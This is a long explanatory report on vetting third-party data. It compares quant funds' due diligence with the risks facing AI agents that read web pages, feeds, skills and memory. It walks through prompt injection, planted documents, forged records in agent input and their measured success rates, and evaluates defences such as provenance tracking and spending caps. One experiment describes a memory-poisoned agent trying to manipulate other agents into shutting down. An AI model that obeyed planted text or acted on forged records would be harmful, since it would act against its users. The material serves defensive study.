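# Vetting the provenance of third-party data used by autonomous AI agents

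## How funds buy outside data and how AI agents read it

Many organisations act on data that somebody else collected. Careful ones check its provenance, meaning the record of where the data originated and who handled or changed it on the way. They also check whether they have permission to use it and whether it is accurate. Quantitative investment funds, or quant funds, which make their trading decisions mainly with statistical models, buy a lot of outside data, lose money when it is wrong, and have built up a routine for vetting it. AI agents, which are language models that pursue a task over many steps by calling software tools and acting on what they return, now face a similar problem. Much of what they act on comes from outside, usually with far less checking than a fund would do. Some of the funds' checks might also protect an agent, but others need conditions that an agent rarely has.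 For example, a check that works on a supplier under contract may do nothing against an anonymous web page.

### What funds buy

Funds apply their routine mostly to alternative data, which is information used for investing that comes from outside company accounts, filings and market prices. No statute defines the term. The law firm Seward & Kissel quotes a 2022 description by US Securities and Exchange Commission staff, which lists examples such as satellite images of retailers' car parks, aggregated card transactions and location data from phones. Funds want this data because it is available early. For example, images can show a chain's car parks filling up weeks before the chain reports its sales.

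Card spending data is a typical example. On Datarade's marketplace page *US Consumer Credit Card Data Providers*, Envestnet Yodlee advertises spending records from more than 15 million active users, going back to 2011. Its competitor Consumer Edge advertises data from more than 100 million credit and debit cards, linked to over 30,000 brands. These figures come from the sellers themselves. Private data also has users outside investing. In October 2025, when a government shutdown was interrupting official US statistics, the chair of the Federal Reserve cited private datasets from PriceStats, Adobe and ADP, according to the trade publication A-Team Insight.

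Estimates of how many investment firms use such data vary. Lowenstein Sandler's *AI's Integration Into Alternative Data Fuels New Opportunities and Challenges* (2026), a law firm's survey of 107 people at hedge funds, private equity firms and venture capital firms, put the share at 90%, up from 67% a year earlier. Part of that increase probably reflects who answered the survey. Coalition Greenwich's *AI Fuels Buy-Side Spending Boom on Alternative Data* (2025) put the share at three-quarters among "buy-side" firms, the ones that invest money.

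### One purchase

Suppose a quant fund wants card-spending data to estimate retailers' sales before the retailers report them. It finds a vendor, a company that collects or processes data and sells access to it. The vendor sends a description sheet, called a "tear sheet", that lists the number of cards, the length of the history and the delay before each transaction appears in the data. Even these basic details can be inconsistent. For example, Yodlee's marketplace entry gives the delay as two days in one line and one day in the next, and a fund that trades on the data would want to know which is correct.

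If the sheet looks promising, the fund sends a due diligence questionnaire (DDQ), a standard set of questions about the vendor's data, sources, rights and controls. One widely available version is the *Data Provider Due Diligence Questionnaire (“DDQ”)* (2024) from the Financial Information Services Division (FISD), an industry association for financial data. It opens with a request for documents, including a list of the fields in the data and a sample of fewer than 100 rows that is more than three months old. A person can read a sample that small, and its age makes it less useful for trading. The age matters because the fund does not yet know whether the data contains material non-public information (MNPI), which is information not widely known that could affect a reasonable investor's decision to trade.

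The fund then tests the data in a trial. The Standards Board for Alternative Investments (SBAI), which sets standards for hedge funds and similar managers, drafted a model agreement for this stage. The *Standardised Trial Data License Agreement Template* (2019) provides for a free 90-day trial. The vendor supplies the full history except the latest three months, or the latest two if the history is shorter than a year, so the fund can study the data but cannot trade on the most recent part.

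A-Team Insight's *Why Good Data Still Doesn’t Get Licensed* recounts a conference panel where data buyers discussed what happens during those 90 days. A data scientist spends about a month looking for gaps and odd values and checking whether the dataset is point-in-time, which means that the vendor stores the data as it stood on each past date and keeps later corrections separate. A quantitative researcher then takes another month or two to test for alpha, the extra return that the data might bring. Lawyers work in parallel or come in towards the end. Three months is therefore enough only when the process goes smoothly, and a large fund with several strategies often needs longer.

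Funds probably reject most datasets for ordinary commercial reasons. In a poll of the conference audience, the most common reason for not buying was too little alpha. The panellists estimated that compliance concerns end roughly 10% of purchases in progress. That is a guess by a few practitioners, but it suggests that questions about sources and rights do stop some deals.

If the fund buys the data, the two sides sign a licence. It normally includes warranties, which are contractual promises that stated facts are true, with a remedy if they are false. The card data then arrives as a feed, a source that repeatedly delivers updated data by file, interface or search. This fund might receive one new file each morning.

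Vetting continues after the first review because a good dataset can get worse. A vendor may lose a bank that supplied a tenth of its cards, or change how it matches transactions to shops. FISD publishes a scorecard for rating vendors on more than 70 attributes, including product quality and risk management, and customers can repeat the rating as often as they like. The conference panel said due diligence should start again when a vendor adds generative AI to an existing product, because a fund's compliance team considers this a material change even though the vendor may consider it an upgrade. Some monitoring is now automatic. *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a commentary from the McCombs School of Business, reports that an AI system at Man Group, a large London investment manager, flags anomalies in alternative data before they reach live trading signals.

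### One agent task

A small manufacturer, for example, might need 5,000 cardboard boxes by the end of the month. Its purchasing manager could tell an AI agent to find a supplier, stay under a set budget and place the order.

The agent starts with a search engine, which returns a page of titles and short extracts. The search engine is an outside party, and it has already shaped the outcome, because the agent will open perhaps six of the links and not read the rest. The agent then reads web pages that anyone could have written, such as suppliers' own sites, a directory, and a forum thread complaining about late deliveries.

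The manufacturer may also pay for a licensed feed. IBISWorld, an industry research company, sells access to its database for use in AI tools, and its *Build industry intelligence into your tech stack* advertises supplier landscapes and price benchmarks for more than 1,000 categories of purchase. The agent uses this data to learn what boxes should cost. It finds the current price by calling a tool, here a price and stock lookup on a supplier's ordering system, which returns a line of text with a number in it.

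Last, the agent consults its own stored notes. One, from an earlier job, records that a supplier made a late delivery in March. Although the note is now in the agent's memory, its content came from an email or page the agent read at the time, so it is only as reliable as that source. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* points out that an agent can keep acting on corrupt information in its memory long after the original source is gone.

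These sources all reach the model through retrieval, which means fetching outside documents or records and placing them in the model's input while it works. The manager's instruction, the forum complaint and the price benchmark all end up as text in the same input. This allows prompt injection, in which someone places text in outside data that makes the agent act against its user's intention.

Of everything the agent has read, the licensed feed is the most like what a fund buys, because it comes with a named vendor, a contract and someone to call. But the vendor's name can be dropped before a person sees the result. IBISWorld explains in its help pages that an AI model often credits the company in its reply, but that this "isn't guaranteed" unless the customer's setup requires it. The manager who reviews the order may see a benchmark price next to a figure from a forum, with nothing to tell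 them apart.

### Four questions about any dataset

The fund and the manufacturer both need to know where the data came from, whether they may use it, whether it is accurate, and whether anyone has altered it. These are separate questions, because a dataset can pass on any three and fail on the fourth.

A dataset's stated origin can be wrong even when nothing else is. Suppose a retired clerk compiled a spreadsheet of shipping delays that now circulates as a port authority's own record. She lets anyone use it, all her figures are correct, and the file is exactly as she posted it. The false attribution will matter later, when a buyer keeps relying on one person's hobby because they think a port authority vouches for the numbers.

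A dataset can fail vetting on permission alone. For example, a fund might buy card records from a budgeting app it knows well. The files arrive intact and the totals match what retailers later report, but the app's users shared their records to get help with their budgets and never agreed to let the app sell them.

Data can be properly licensed and delivered unaltered but still be inaccurate. For example, if a satellite company counts the cars in a retailer's car park, but the retailer shares the car park with a cinema, the counts will overstate how many customers the retailer has.

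Alteration is the least obvious case because altered data can be accurate. Suppose a vendor replaces two years of sales estimates with more accurate ones without telling anybody. The fund knows the vendor, and the licence covers the data. But a backtest, a test of how a dataset or strategy would have performed on past events, now runs on numbers that no trader had at the time, so its results will look too good. Similarly, an agent might read a supplier's page where every price is correct but somebody has added a hidden instruction for agents to order elsewhere. Poisoning, which means planting or altering data so that a system that later reads it reaches a wrong result, doesn't require changing any correct figures.

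The questions are separate, but a buyer who cannot say where data came from will struggle to show any right to use it.

### How the two buyers differ

Man Group, which manages more than $225 billion, evaluated over 220 new datasets in 2025, according to *Man Group's Forterre* (2026), a report from FIA, the futures industry's trade association. That is about four a week at one of the largest buyers of outside data. If each evaluation took the full three months, about 55 would be running at any moment. Respondents to Lowenstein Sandler's survey ranked the cost and time of vetting vendors among their main worries about alternative data.

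AI agents at the hedge fund firm Balyasny go through tens of thousands of documents in a few hours, according to OpenAI's *How Balyasny Asset Management built an AI research engine* (2026). OpenAI is describing a satisfied customer of its own, and the documents include company filings, research and earnings material, whose origin is mostly known, so the example is evidence only about volume. An agent on the open web can also read thousands of pages in a day, but from authors it cannot identify, and with only seconds to decide whether to act on each page.

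Besides having more time, a fund can question the vendor, which answers because it wants the sale. The conference panellists treated the quality of those answers as part of the test. An agent reading a forum post has no one to ask about it. The fund can also choose not to trade until it is satisfied, whereas the box-buying agent is there to place an order. Finally, three months of checking may be reasonable for a feed that will inform trades for five years, but no one would have a person spend even three minutes checking a page that an agent reads once.

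An agent's operator can narrow this gap by limiting the agent's access to the open web. The Frontier Model Forum describes how some developers provide outside tools through directories of vetted ones, which is much closer to how funds buy data.

### Agents as customers for vendors' data

The distinction between the two buyers is also fading. In June 2026, Antoine Forterre, Man Group's finance and operating chief, described agents that the company has trained to work as quantitative researchers, searching 40 years of data for predictors of investment performance alongside human colleagues. Other Man Group agents reduce information about companies to a few key questions, with people still involved, and cut the time for that analysis by 80%. At Balyasny, about 95% of investment teams use the firm's AI platform. One of its agents continuously re-estimates the odds that a merger will go through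 as new outside text comes in, without a three-month pause before using each item.

These two firms are enthusiastic, and less ambitious uses are likely more typical. According to a guide for vendors by FISD (2025), the common uses are searching large collections of licensed documents by meaning, summarising them, and turning text into numerical signals for trading models.

Many data vendors now sell through connectors built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from the AI company Anthropic that lets AI systems reach outside data and tools without a custom link for each one. The London Stock Exchange Group's *Trusted Financial Data for AI* lists Claude, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini among the systems the company served by July 2026. Farrall's *Alternative Data Weekly #301* cites an industry survey by the firm Asymmetrix in which 56% of data providers had launched a connector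 and another 40% were considering one. The extra charge for a connector ranged from nothing to 50% of the subscription price.

Morningstar (2026) told investors in June that roughly 17% of client accounts at PitchBook, its database of private companies, had used the PitchBook connector since January. The full service requires a PitchBook licence, but the AI company pays for a limited version open to people without one. By August, Morningstar was also piloting seats that give access only through the connector.

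If a fund has already vetted PitchBook, an agent that queries it through the connector is using a known source under contract. But A-Team Insight expects institutions to end up with many connectors, each with its own way of checking identity and keeping records, and the big content vendors have been vague about how an individual user's permissions carry through. Vetting a connector also doesn't cover the web pages an agent opens outside it.

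The funds have no shared rules for this yet. FISD's Alternative Data Council, whose working groups wrote the questionnaire and much of the other paperwork used in buying data, has already added generative AI questions for vendors. But as of early October 2026, FISD's *Alternative Data Council* page still listed "Best practices in compliance for Agentic AI" in its queue of new projects.

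## Where data can be tampered with and what that does to an agent

Tampering is a deliberate change to data, or to the thing the data measures, meant to make whoever relies on it reach a wrong result or take an action they did not intend. An example is holding a hair dryer to an airport thermometer to raise its reading. Publishing false data from scratch also counts. Data can also be wrong without anyone intending it. If the thermometer breaks and shows 40 degrees in January, the reading is an error. If the feed keeps repeating yesterday's temperature, the data is stale. If the thermometer stands next to a runway that warms the air, its readings are biased, meaning they are wrong in the same direction every day.

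Unlike errors, staleness and bias, tampering can be targeted. Random errors partly cancel out when a fund averages thousands of readings, and the fund can correct a steady bias once it has measured it. But someone who tampers with data can change only the reading that money depends on, so ten years of accurate readings are weak evidence that nobody will tamper with tomorrow's.

### From the sensor to the agent

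The hair dryer example comes from a real case, though the use of a hair dryer is only a theory. In April 2026, Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reported on an investigation into suspected tampering at Charles de Gaulle Airport in Paris. Polymarket, a website where people bet on real events, settled its Paris temperature bets on readings from a single sensor there, beside a public road. Engadget's *Someone allegedly used a hairdryer to rig Polymarket weather bets* reports that an unknown user made about $34,000 from sudden jumps in the recorded temperature. One trader staked $119 on 15 April and won $21,398, according to Oddity Central's *Gamblers Allegedly Tamper with Weather Station Sensors to Win Polymarket Bets*. The French weather service, Météo-France, complained to the airport police, citing physical findings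 on the instrument. No other station in the Paris area recorded the jump.

The tampering didn't depend on any failure after the sensor. The false temperature reading came from Météo-France's own instrument, so a digital signature on the file would only have confirmed that the data came from Météo-France.

Gamblers also attacked weather data in the 1920s, but further along its route. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Americans who bet on the temperature offered government weather officials up to $1,000 to falsify the hourly record. In St. Louis, some gamblers altered the figures while messenger boys were carrying them to the newspapers. More recently, Schneier (2026) notes in *Hacking Polymarket*, Polymarket gamblers threatened a journalist because his story was being used to verify an event.

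A publisher can also be the attacker. In early 2026 a BBC journalist wrote a blog post falsely claiming that he was a world-class hot dog eater. According to Futurism, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the claim within 24 hours, but Anthropic's Claude was not. Some replies said the post might be a joke, so he added a line saying it was not satire, which seemed to work. The OECD's register of AI incidents and hazards lists the test as *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026). Gizmodo later found that Google had stopped repeating the claim.

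The subject's obscurity probably helped, since few other pages are likely to have ranked journalists by how many hot dogs they eat. But many commercial questions are nearly as obscure. A search consultant told the BBC that a company can publish a list of the best waterproof shoes and put its own brand first. A box supplier could publish a similar list of box suppliers.

*AI Agent Traps*, a 2026 Google DeepMind survey by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, describes how a website can detect a visiting agent and serve it a page that looks identical to the human version but contains planted text. A person who opens the page to check it may therefore not see what the agent saw.

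Data from honest sources can also be altered while a vendor processes it. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank, isn't a commercial vendor, but it does similar work when it combines reports from Ukraine into a map of the front line. In November 2025 somebody edited the map to show a Russian advance on the town of Myrnohrad. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* found that the edit coincided with the settling of a Polymarket bet that relied on the map. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* reported that some bettors stood to make as much as 33,000% and that ISW had removed the employee involved. ISW (2025) called the edit unauthorised and said that staff had taken it down before the next day's work began. A customer who checked the map after that would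 have found nothing wrong.

Agents often have an extra layer of processing in "skills", packages of instructions and code that users install to give an agent new abilities. A skill that fetches or cleans data is in much the same position as a vendor. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a campaign that planted more than 1,000 malicious skills in one public directory. Some posed as trading and productivity tools while stealing passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. The paper also cites an audit of 42,447 skills in which 26.1% had at least one security weakness, though most weaknesses are presumably accidental.

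The next place data can be tampered with is the search index or document store the agent retrieves from. An attacker rarely has to break into it. Franklin and colleagues point out that it can be enough to publish a page that a scraper will collect, or to upload a file to a company wiki that the agent indexes automatically.

An agent's stored notes are a document store too. In an experiment in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an outsider got an agent to save a link to a "constitution" in its memory file. The outsider, who could still edit the document, later added "holidays" on which the agent was supposed to behave in set ways. On one of these, a supposed security test day, the agent tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down. Checking the document when the agent saved the link would have missed this, because the outsider added the harmful text later.

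The last place is the agent's own input, where text from all these sources ends up side by side. An attacker can tamper with it without access to the agent's computer, just by writing something that the model will mistake for another part of the input.

### False facts, false origins and false instructions

Suppose one of the supplier pages that the box-buying agent reads is hostile. The page could list a false delivery time, which the agent accepts as fact. It could include text made to look like output from the manufacturer's own ordering system, so that the agent attributes it to the wrong source. Or it could contain an instruction to order from somebody else, which the agent might obey. Researchers call this last kind of attack *instruction injection*, the best-known form of prompt injection. An agent that never obeys outside text can still believe the false delivery time and order from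 a supplier that can't deliver on time.

If a fund's model reads only numbers, an attacker can feed it false facts but has almost no way to give it false instructions. Suppose the model multiplies a retailer's card spending by five to estimate its total sales. If someone adds $1 million to the spending figure, the estimate rises by $5 million, and the fund may buy too many shares. But no figure in that column can make the model send an email or trade a different company, because the fund's programmers decided in advance what each column means and what the model does with it. A figure also can't change which vendor the fund's system records as the source. Someone could still put a counterfeit file in the vendor's delivery folder, or send a malformed file that exploits a bug in the program that loads it, but neither attack exploits the model itself.

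This protection weakens when a fund uses a language model to turn text into numbers. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, describes an experiment in which researchers altered one day's headlines with look-alike letters and hidden text. Annual returns fell by 3.67 percentage points on average and 17.70 in the worst case. FinBERT, a small language model that scores financial text as positive or negative, gave wrong scores 67% or 99% of the time, depending on the alteration. FinBERT outputs only a score, so hidden text can make the score wrong but cannot make FinBERT do anything else.

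A full trading agent can fail in more ways. In another experiment from the survey, a rival changed how market data was presented but none of the numbers, and the agent's pricing shifted. The output of a model that used only the numbers would not have changed.

Franklin and colleagues sort attacks differently, by the part of an agent's work that each one affects.

| Class of trap | What it affects | Example |
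|---|---|---|
| Content injection | What the agent perceives | Instructions in parts of a web page that people don't see |
| Semantic manipulation | Its reasoning | A page full of authoritative-sounding praise for a product |
| Cognitive state | Its memory and learning | False statements in a document store |
| Behavioural control | Its actions | An email that gets the agent to send out private data |
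| Systemic | Many agents at once | A signal that sends them all after the same limited resource |
| Human-in-the-loop | The person supervising | Misleading summaries that wear down the reviewer's attention |

The Google DeepMind study collects other people's experiments, and their results vary a lot. In one experiment on 280 web pages, hidden instructions changed 15% to 29% of the summaries, depending on the model. In another, simple planted instructions partly diverted agents in up to 86% of scenarios, but attackers reached their full goal much less often. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"* quotes Franklin as saying that every type of trap has a documented demonstration, but the paper itself describes the systemic and human-in-the-loop classes as more theoretical.

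The taxonomy also has no separate class for data with a forged origin. The closest example is an attack that used fake phone notifications, which agents treated as coming from the operating system. It succeeded up to 93% of the time.

### Planted documents

The standard early experiment on planted facts is PoisonedRAG, which Zou and colleagues released in 2024. They tested systems that retrieve a few passages and answer a question from them. For each target question, they added five texts to a database of millions, and the system gave their chosen answer about 90% of the time. Each planted text had to resemble the question closely enough for the search to find it, and had to lead the model to the chosen answer once retrieved. The system normally retrieved five passages, so all five could be planted, leaving the model nothing to compare them with.

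Later work made the setting harder for the attacker. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026) plants one, three or five of the ten passages that an agent retrieves, written as formal scholarship, neutral news or hedged rumour. It measures the "drift rate", the share of the agent's verdicts that are wrong, so an agent that declines to answer does not count as misled. This measure suits a purchasing agent, for which stopping usually does less harm than placing a wrong order. But a low drift rate is not much use if the agent nearly always declines, so the share of refusals matters as well.

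Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well* let the agent keep searching, so it could in principle discover that a page was false. The researchers used 641 hard questions that normally take several searches. For each, they chose a wrong answer another model had given and generated a page to support it. They tested two open-weight models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and counted an attack as successful only if the agent's final answer matched the planted one exactly.

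When the researchers put the planted page directly into the search results, about 80% of answers matched it, and accuracy fell to nearly zero. It made little difference whether the page appeared in the first search or the fifth, although the larger model recovered slightly when the page appeared late. The agents also searched less after reading it. They looked for confirmation, often found none, and gave the planted answer anyway, with higher stated confidence than agents working from clean documents. An operator therefore can't use an agent's stated confidence to filter out this kind of attack.

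The researchers then mixed one planted page per question into a collection of more than 100,000 clean documents and left the agent to find it. The larger model gave the planted answer 22.9% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 21.9% to 9.0%. Most of the drop from 80% probably occurred because the agent often didn't find the planted page. If the page still misled the agent 80% of the time once it appeared, the agent found it for roughly 29% of the questions. The researchers also tested an attacker who knew the subject but not the exact question, by writing three pages per question, each about a single fact in it. The attack still succeeded 18.5% of the time.

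These figures warrant some caution. The larger model answered only about a fifth of the questions correctly even with clean documents, so it seldom had a correct answer to weigh against the false one. Both models date from 2025, and stronger ones may do better. Salesforce also sells protection against such attacks. Still, an agent typically searches for things it doesn't already know, so hard questions are a reasonable test.

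Experiments on trading agents had similar results. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes AutoRedTrader, a system that writes fake financial news and refines it based on how the agent reacts. Of its fake items, 69% reached the agent's decision and 26.7% changed the trade. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) compared false facts with false instructions over 10,000 simulated decisions on 15 stocks. Fabricated news succeeded 62% of the time, versus 14% for instructions meant to take control of the agent.

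The fabricated news worked because it had the same marks of credibility as real news. *Fake News, Real Crashes* concludes that no filter can tell the two apart from their content alone. It also recommends that researchers report both how often attacks get past a filter and how often the filter blocks real news. A filter that blocked everything would stop every attack but leave the agent with no news to trade on.

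### Forged records in the agent's input

Much of an agent's input consists of records that software assembles. An email record, for example, has a sender field, which the mail service fills in, and a body, where the sender can write anything. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, call the sender field trusted data and the body untrusted data. In *agent data injection*, the attacker writes body text that imitates the structure of a record. The model may then read part of one email as a separate email from someone else.

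A language model infers where each field begins and ends from how the text looks, so even a rough imitation of a field boundary can mislead it. An ordinary program would not make this mistake, because it finds the boundaries by exact rules.

Choi and colleagues also state the difference formally. Let I be the user's instruction, T the trusted data, U the untrusted data, and A the attacker's text, which always arrives inside U. The sign ≈ means the model produces almost the same output in both cases.

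Instruction injection: model(I, T, U + A) ≈ model(I + A, T, U)

Agent data injection: model(I, T, U + A) ≈ model(I, T + A, U)

In the first line, the agent treats the attacker's text as a command. In the second, the agent still does what the user asked, but it works from a forged record.

The attack worked on real products. When connected to email, ChatGPT and Claude attributed messages to people who had not sent them. The coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI all accepted a forged record of a code review. An attacker proposed a harmful change to a program and included a fake tool result showing harmless code in the description. The agent concluded that it had already read the code and that merging it was safe. All three agents asked the user for approval before merging, but the reasoning they displayed relied on the forged record, so approval alone could not prevent the attack.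 Choi and colleagues warn that the same method could forge price comparisons for a shopping agent. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports.

In tests of six models on their own, forged records succeeded 31.3% to 43.3% of the time in JSON, a common format for data with named fields, and 33.3% to 100% of the time in web page elements. A second test used a complete agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, in simulated email, banking, travel and workplace chat tasks. With no added defence, 0.2% of 935 instruction attacks succeeded, compared with 49.1% of 108 forged-data attacks. Across all the defences tested, instruction attacks succeeded 0.0% to 0.7% of the time, and forged-data attacks up to 50.0%.

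Several defences failed because they checked for the wrong thing. A filter that scans incoming text for planted commands caught none of the 108 forged-data attacks because the attacks contained no commands. A second model, which checks whether the agent's actions fit the user's request, let 94 of the attacks through because the actions did fit. It passed the other 14 to a human reviewer but gave the right reason for only one.

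Instruction injection isn't solved either. The 935 attacks came from a public test set, and developers may have trained their models to resist similar attacks. On another test set, *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, persuasive planted instructions succeeded in 25% of tasks on average across six models, from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1. Both sets of figures come from models that are no longer the newest, and an attacker who keeps trying new wordings may succeed more often than either set suggests.

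### Marking trusted and untrusted data separately

One defence is to mark each piece of input so that the model can tell which parts came from a source its operator trusts. Choi and colleagues tested how much protection this and other defences gave, and how much they reduced the number of ordinary tasks completed.

| Defence | Forged-data attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
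| No added defence | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random codes on field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent (rules on permitted tool calls) | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL, strict mode (tracks where data came from) | 0% | 36.5% |

With random codes, the software adds an unpredictable string to the name of every genuine field and instructs the model to rely only on fields that carry it. An attacker who can't guess the string can't forge a convincing sender field. This adds little overhead, but it fails when the agent processes a whole list. For example, an agent totaling a bank history still included a fake transaction that carried the wrong code. The method also needs named fields, so it could protect the price lookup in the box-buying task but not the forum thread about late deliveries.

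A cruder option is to strip out any character that could imitate the structure of a record. In tests on JSON, this cut the attack success rate to between 0% and 3.0%, but the rate of correct answers on clean data fell from 81.2–84.8% to 67.9–72.3%. It also damaged web addresses and file paths, which the models needed.

Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, build the marking into the model itself. The software labels every token, or small unit of text, as coming from the operator, the model's own earlier output, the user or an outside source. A language model decides how much weight each token gives to another by computing a score from their content, and this design adds a term that depends on the two labels:

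score = content match + b(label of the reading token, label of the token it reads)

Before the final stage of training, b is set to a strongly negative value where tokens in the model's output or the user's text would attend to an outside token, and to zero elsewhere; training then adjusts these values. On three test sets unlike the training data, planted instructions succeeded at most 0.05% of the time across four small models. Attacks designed with full access to one of the models succeeded less than 2% of the time, compared with about 50% without the defence.

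The altered models seem almost as useful as the originals on general requests. A judge model preferred their answers to the originals' 48.8% to 60.9% of the time for three of the models and 42.7% of the time for the fourth, Mistral-7B. A score of 50% means no difference. But these requests included no outside documents. In the injection training data, too, only the planted command was labeled as outside data, while the passage around it counted as user input. An agent reading a real web page can't tell which sentence an attacker added, so it would have to label the whole page as outside data, including the information it needs, such as a price. The results therefore don't show whether a model that gives outside text so little weight can still use it.

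### Tracking which data influenced which action

Labels can also follow data through later steps. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses one model to plan the work from the user's request alone and another, with no access to tools, to read outside text and return values from it. The system labels each value with its source and checks it against a set of rules before the agent acts. In tests by Choi and colleagues, using two models without tracking let 25.0% of forged-data attacks through. Normal tracking let through only slightly fewer, 23.1%, because a bug dropped the labels when the reading model extracted values. Strict mode, which also tracks indirect influence, such as when outside data determines the next step, stopped every attack.

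It also stopped more than half of the ordinary tasks that the undefended agent could finish. This is hard to avoid, because nearly everything an agent does after reading a web page depends on that page in some way.

*PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a looser rule, under which outside data may supply details but the kind of action and its target must come from the user or the operator. Suppose a user tells an agent to pay an invoice to account B, and the invoice contains a line redirecting the money to account C. The agent may take the amount from the invoice but not the recipient. PROVISO is a controller that learns this kind of judgement from examples and chooses between the agent's proposed course of action and an alternative. With PROVISO, 0.28% of attacks using planted instructions succeeded, and the agent completed 87.63% of ordinary tasks. With SecAlign, which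 trains the model itself to resist planted instructions, the agent completed 88.66% of the tasks, but 3.46% of attacks succeeded. With a defence that restricts the agent's tools, it completed only 71.13% of the tasks.

That is a much better tradeoff than CaMeL's strict mode, but against an easier threat, since the test used planted instructions, not forged records. The researchers did not test attacks designed to beat PROVISO. Both courses of action also had to be run in a restorable copy of the environment before the controller chose one, and a buyer can't test a real order with a real supplier this way. Outside text reached the controller mixed into those two trial runs, without a separate label, so the result may come more from comparing alternatives than from tracking sources.

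The rule doesn't suit every job. In the invoice example, it would stop a forged recipient but not a forged amount. The manager who wants boxes is relying on the agent to find a supplier, so the recipient has to come from outside data. The manager could give the agent a list of approved suppliers, but then it couldn't use a cheaper one it found.

Even perfect tracking leaves the agent's judgement exposed. Qu and colleagues give the example of an agent that reviews a scientific paper containing the claim that leading experts consider it the best work in its field. The agent then writes too favourable a review without taking any unauthorised action. They propose a condition called judgement integrity, which in simplified form is:

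J(q, d + δ) = J(q, d)

Here J is the agent's decision, q the user's request, d the data the agent has to read, and δ an addition that should not change the decision, such as empty praise. None of the defences reviewed guarantees that the decision stays the same when δ is added. This condition also wouldn't cover every false fact. Even a careful reader would take a false delivery date into account, for example, because it is relevant to the decision.

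### Capping what one source can trigger

Funds expect some of their signals to be wrong, so they cap how much they may hold in any one investment. An agent's operator can similarly cap what a single source can trigger. For example, a price from one web page might be enough to shortlist a supplier but not to release a payment above £500.

A cap on an agent's losses works even if nobody detects the attack. If an attack succeeds with probability p and the cap is L, the expected loss per attempt is at most p × L. At the 62% success rate in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, a $1,000 cap keeps the expected loss to $620 per attempt, while a $100,000 cap allows $62,000. A low cap also gives people less reason to try, since someone who would heat an airport sensor for $21,398 probably wouldn't do it for $50.

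*Fake News, Real Crashes* recommends combining limits based on position size with provenance checks, but researchers have tested few such limits. The nearest result is for Progent, whose rules restrict which tools an agent may use and with what values. Progent cut the success rate of forged-data attacks from 49.1% to 22.2%, but it also lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks by about five percentage points. The attacks that still worked show how hard it is to write rules that cover everything an attacker might change. A spending cap could disrupt ordinary work more than Progent's rules did, depending on where the operator sets it. If a normal order of 5,000 boxes costs £3,000, a £500 cap sends every such order to a person for approval, and the agent saves the manager little work beyond the search.

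The operator also needs to know which source triggered which action. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found that studies of the data reaching trading agents control what was available on each date but don't record which inputs each decision used. NextFund was the only system it reviewed that logged the path from evidence to trade.

A cap on each page does little if one person can publish fifty pages, and voting between sources has the same problem. The operator would have to apply the cap to everything under common control, but it is often hard to establish who owns what on the open web.

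Each cap also applies to only one agent. The Decoder describes a scenario from Franklin in which a fake financial report leads many trading agents to sell at once. Each agent could stay within its own cap while their combined sales pushed the price down. Preventing this would require a cap at a broker or exchange that sees all their orders.

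## Establishing where data came from

An operator who wants to limit the actions one source can trigger must first know which source each item came from. Provenance, the record of the data's origin and handling, should show this, but it is easy to confuse with three related properties. Data is authentic if the source it names sent it, has integrity if nobody has changed it since, and is true if it matches the facts.

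Suppose a supplier emails a price list to a manufacturer that needs boxes. The list is authentic if the supplier sent it, and it has integrity if every price arrived as the supplier wrote it. The manufacturer could confirm both without learning that the supplier copied the prices from a wholesaler's March catalogue and added 10%, which is part of the list's provenance. Even knowing all this, the manufacturer might not know whether the supplier will sell at those prices.

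### Three hard cases

A genuine source can be wrong, as the temperature sensor at the Paris airport apparently was. Language models repeat such errors when they cite their sources faithfully. *Cited but Unused* (2026) replaced facts in the passages that models used to answer questions. When asked when the last season of the reality show *Jersey Shore* aired, a model answered 2029, cited two passages, and added that the dates seemed unusually high. The altered passages did give 2029, so a checker that only compares each claim with the cited passage would have approved the answer.

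A true claim can also have no traceable origin. Suppose an anonymous forum user correctly reports that a box factory flooded overnight. A buyer who ignores every claim without provenance could still order from that factory. But to believe the report, the buyer needs some reason other than its provenance.

Agents themselves produce many untraceable claims. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) examined what agents write into a memory that other agents read. One way to find false entries was to trace them to feeds known to be false. For agents running on Meta's Llama models, tracing missed 1,524 false assertions and flagged 120 entries that asserted nothing false. An agent can repeat a falsehood without naming its source, or mention a false source without endorsing it.

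The hardest case is a doubtful claim that passes through a respected aggregator. Suppose somebody guesses online that cardboard prices will rise 8%. A trade newsletter prints the guess as what "market sources expect", and a well-known data company adds the newsletter's figure to its price forecast. The forecast is authentic and nobody has altered it in transit, but the figure now carries the data company's name even though nobody has checked it. Copying on the web can also make an unchecked claim look reliable. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) describes agents that require several sources for a claim but count mirrored copies of one page as separate sources.

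An aggregator sometimes improves a claim, for example by phoning ten mills to ask about their prices. To know whether it has, a buyer has to find out what the aggregator did.

### What funds ask vendors

FISD's due diligence questionnaire is largely a way to get this history from the vendor. It defines "Data" to include anything the vendor used, directly or indirectly, to create the product. A vendor that sells estimates of retailers' sales must therefore also answer questions about the card records used to produce them.

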